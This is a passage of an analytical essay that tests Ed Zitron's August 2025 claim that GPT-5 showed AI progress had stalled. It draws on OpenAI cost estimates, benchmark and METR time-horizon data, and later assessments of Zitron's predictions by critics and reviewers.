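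The research group Epoch AI came closer to Altman's view. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's revenue and costs from 7 August to 11 December 2025, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were its main models. They put revenue at about $6 billion and inference at about $4 billion, including the cost of serving free users. That left a gross margin of around 30%, which is low for a software company. Spending on staff, marketing and administration used up the rest, before counting the cost of developing the models.

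These estimates are hard to reconcile with Zitron's documents. Epoch AI's method implies that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in all of 2025, while Zitron's figures reach $8.67 billion by the end of September. Neither source separates ChatGPT's costs from those of OpenAI's other products. Epoch AI also assumed that inference spending rose in step with revenue during the year, so its estimate could not show a jump in the cost of each answer when OpenAI introduced the router.

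## Did GPT-5 show that progress had stalled?

Zitron objected to the cost of running ChatGPT partly because he thought OpenAI was getting very little for its money. During August 2025 he went from calling GPT-5 a letdown to declaring that the era of language models was nearly over. GPT-5 was a small improvement on OpenAI's best earlier model, but much better models have followed.

### Four meanings of "stalled"

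People who said in August 2025 that AI had stalled could mean quite different things:

1. New models are no better than old ones.
2. New models are better, but each improvement costs more than the last.
3. New models are better only because they use more tokens on each answer.
4. New models get higher test scores, but people can't do anything useful with them that they couldn't do before.

In his first post, on 8 August, Zitron complained about the money. He wrote that after three years and "multiple half-billion-dollar training runs", OpenAI had produced a model that was better only to some "indeterminate" degree. A week later, on his podcast, he complained about usefulness, calling GPT-5 "much more of the same" and saying it offered nothing "really new or interesting". He added the complaint about tokens on 25 August, in his Where's Your Ed At guide to arguing with boosters. He wrote that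 the companies had hit "a wall of diminishing returns", could make their models do more only by having them use more tokens, and were "out of ideas".

Zitron never explicitly said that GPT-5 was no better than older models, although he came close with "the same old shit". He acknowledged that the extra tokens produced "a more accurate response". Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* stated outright that "the tech really isn't getting better." A higher benchmark score is enough to refute Futurism's claim, but refuting Zitron's complaints requires other evidence.

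### How the argument fits together

Zitron didn't set out his argument in one place. Put together from the August pieces, it goes like this:

1. GPT-5 is barely better than the models before it.
2. OpenAI needed years and several half-billion-dollar training runs to make it.
3. Reasoning is the only way left to improve language models, and it works by using more tokens.
4. AI companies already have all the money, talent and computing power they could need, so a shortage of resources can't explain the poor results.
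5. Therefore the companies have run out of ideas, and the era of language models is nearly over.

Zitron makes the point about resources in reply to people who say that AI is still in its early days. He argues that young technologies struggle because they are obscure and short of money, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are neither. In his view, the industry had "speed-run the entire Large Language Model era" thanks to its "effectively infinite resources".

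### Was GPT-5 barely better?

The answer depends on which model GPT-5 is compared with. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, argued that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 in comparison with much older technology. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on the same test.

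Some comparisons made GPT-5's improvement look small because GPT-4's scores had left less room for gains. New Scientist had reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5 gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3. When Lovely asked for examples, the reporter cited HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 67-point gain on that test because only 33 points were left.

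The research group METR uses a measure with no such ceiling, which it calls a model's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
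| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, while GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Lovely thought these figures suggested a slight slowdown, but the time between releases also fell, from 34 months to 29. On Epoch AI's ratios, the horizon doubled about every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so by this measure progress did not slow.

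Benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, and Lovely cites METR's own research on this. In one experiment, AI tools slowed programmers down even though the programmers thought the tools were helping. In another, code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work. But people who went back to GPT-4 also noticed the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* quotes Peter Gostev, who tried a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and reported that none of the code it wrote worked.

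Zitron's case isn't much stronger if he was comparing GPT-5 with what OpenAI had been selling for "the last year or two". OpenAI's best model was GPT-4 two years earlier and GPT-4o one year earlier. An early version of GPT-4o scored 9.3% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, while OpenAI reported almost 97% for GPT-5 Pro.

Zitron's argument is strong only if GPT-5 is compared with o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Mowshowitz agreed that the step from o3 was modest, because "o1 and o3 already covered a lot of ground". He also quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the jump from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 a year later was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lovely suggested that OpenAI could have named o3 GPT-5. Zitron would then have had much less to write about, because the August release would have been a routine update.

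GPT-5 didn't pull far ahead of its competitors. The forecaster Peter Wildeford noted that it was about level with Google's and xAI's models on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and that it failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. This was bad news for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the technology had stalled, since rivals can also catch up by improving quickly.

### What the half-billion-dollar runs produced

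The training runs Zitron kept mentioning belonged to an OpenAI project called Orion. Newport's New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* describes how OpenAI's leaders expected Orion to be far better than GPT-4 but found by autumn 2024 that it wasn't. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 came about differently. Companies train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, developers refine it, for example by rewarding it for reaching correct answers. Each new generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much computing power as the last, almost all of it for pretraining. On that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 calculations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

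Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. The techniques behind reasoning models had made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model pretrained for $20 million could perform equally well after the same $2 million of post-training. These numbers are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

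So Zitron attributed the cost of GPT-4.5's training runs to GPT-5. Those half-billion-dollar runs are evidence that extra pretraining had worked badly for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve by other means. Zitron could fairly answer that OpenAI still had to pay for the failed runs. Progress was also getting more expensive, even though the final training run was getting cheaper. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

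OpenAI also had less computing power than it wanted. Altman said the company could have made "another giant model", but that a "big GPU crunch" would have left it unable to serve everyone who wanted to use the model. Zitron knew about the shortage. Ten days before he wrote that AI companies had "plenty of compute", he told his podcast listeners that OpenAI was "running out of capacity".

### Were extra tokens the only source of gains?

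Zitron was right that the industry had come to depend on reasoning. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities, found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. For models that don't reason, it had risen by 6 points a year, so the case for a slowdown would have been strong without reasoning.

But he was wrong to think that reasoning is just generating more tokens. Longer answers help a model only if its developers have trained it to reason well, and they can keep improving that training. GPT-5, for example, beat o3 on OpenAI's programming test with fewer tokens. An article from the University of Edinburgh makes a similar mistake when it speculates that GPT-5 Thinking might be little more than older models answering repeated queries.

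Companies had also found a very productive idea, reasoning models, less than a year earlier, so it is odd to describe them as out of ideas. Epoch AI later calculated that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration started in April 2024, well before GPT-5 and only a few months before reasoning models reached the public.

A more serious worry was that reasoning might not carry over to unfamiliar problems. Newport cites a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which found that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a certain level of complexity. Researchers at Arizona State University called such reasoning "a brittle mirage". Zitron mentioned recent papers of this kind on his podcast. If the papers were right, models would keep doing well on familiar tests but do worse than hoped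 on other problems.

### Zitron among the critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had doubted language models for years, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Since 2022 he had argued that the "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to improve as companies make them larger, might stop holding. He objects to relying on scale, but thinks human-level AI could still arrive in the 2030s with new techniques. After the launch he told the Financial Times that GPT-5 was the icon of the scaling approach "and it didn't work". But OpenAI had deliberately not scaled up GPT-5, so his criticism would have suited GPT-4.5 better.

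Newport accepted that post-training helped, but thought it gave narrower improvements than pretraining once had. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it: "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari." He expected steady, gradual advances, with large changes in a few fields such as programming.

Newport's article also quotes Zitron, but only on money. "This is a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market," he says, and he contrasts the industry's spending with its revenue. He had most to contribute on this subject. Marcus and Newport each offer a reason why language models might stop improving, while Zitron mostly takes the slowdown as given and asks who will pay for it.

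Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access to GPT-5, was impressed. He called his review "GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff" because the model could work out what to build from a vague request, so people would no longer need to give such careful instructions. Zitron read the phrase out on his podcast, added "Wowie zowie", and credited it to Simon Willison. This was an understandable mistake, since Willison's own verdict was that GPT-5 was "just good at stuff". Zitron took the phrase as another sign that nobody could say what ChatGPT was for.

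### What models have done since

In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour. Five months later, GPT-5's was more than twice as long. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but every few months in 2024 and 2025, according to Obsolete. Models kept improving after GPT-5. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, compared with about 147 for o3 that April.

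ARC-AGI-2 is a more direct test of whether models can solve unfamiliar problems, because each of its visual puzzles has a rule that the model must work out from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-5 scored 9.9% that August. Later models have scored far higher, so progress did not stop at GPT-5's level. The scores don't measure how many tokens the answers took, so they can't show how much of the gain came from extra computing while answering.

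Zitron's complaint about usefulness was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now. In his guide he cited Salesforce research in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 58% of single-step tasks and 35% of longer ones. He advised readers to laugh at anyone who said agents could reorganise a whole codebase. By April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper was using agents to reproduce academic papers and to find out how to register her son for a local football club. In The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026), she accepts that in 2024 it was plausible to see AI as a curiosity, useful mainly for cheating on coursework. But she points out that Zitron was still relying on studies of much weaker models from 2024 and 2025.

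### Zitron's record, before and after GPT-5

Well before GPT-5, Zitron had concluded that AI progress was stalling. In the summer of 2024, as Piper recounts, he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" and could do little more than it already did. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. In December 2024 he said AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". He was therefore likely to take GPT-5's disappointing launch as confirmation.

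In January 2026, Zitron repeated the claim, saying that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", according to *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 review of his forecasts by the software engineer Dan Luu. By mid-2026, Luu writes, Zitron had admitted to limited improvement. He had also shifted his emphasis back to money. Asked for his core case against OpenAI and Anthropic in Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic*, he answers that "fundamentally there is no ROI in AI", meaning no return on investment.

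Piper says Zitron also went from arguing in 2024 and 2025 that businesses weren't using AI to alleging in 2026 that AI companies were lying about their revenue. She calls this "basically an admission" that his economic argument had failed. That goes a little far, since a writer can come to suspect fraud for other reasons. But Zitron offered little evidence for his suspicion, and he wrote that he had no proof for one of his theories about OpenAI's revenue.

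Luu is harsher still, concluding that Zitron was wrong on nearly every prediction that had come due and that his reasoning was no better than his results. Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron, which is a reason to read the review with some care, but he also expects it to contain errors and discloses how he made it. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, read the posts behind them, and dropped any that could not be proved wrong. A Reddit user had scored Zitron as wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse, but Luu did not count that forecast because Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money.

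Luu first scored one of Zitron's forecasts as being about GPT-5, but a reader pointed out that Zitron probably meant GPT-4.5. Luu agreed and corrected his review, adding that the original wording was unclear. If the reader was right, the forecast was about a model that did disappoint people in the industry.

Luu's case doesn't depend on METR's time horizons, which he considers misleading. He prefers to judge models by using them. He reports that with a few minutes of his own time, he can now get AI to write a new text search engine and a compiler to make it run fast. He thinks the project would have cost over a million dollars in programmers' pay before language models.

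Zitron doesn't appear to have answered Luu directly. When Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* In the same interview, he estimated that language models, without the "insane financialization", were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. That is $20 billion less than the estimate he gave Newport in August 2025.
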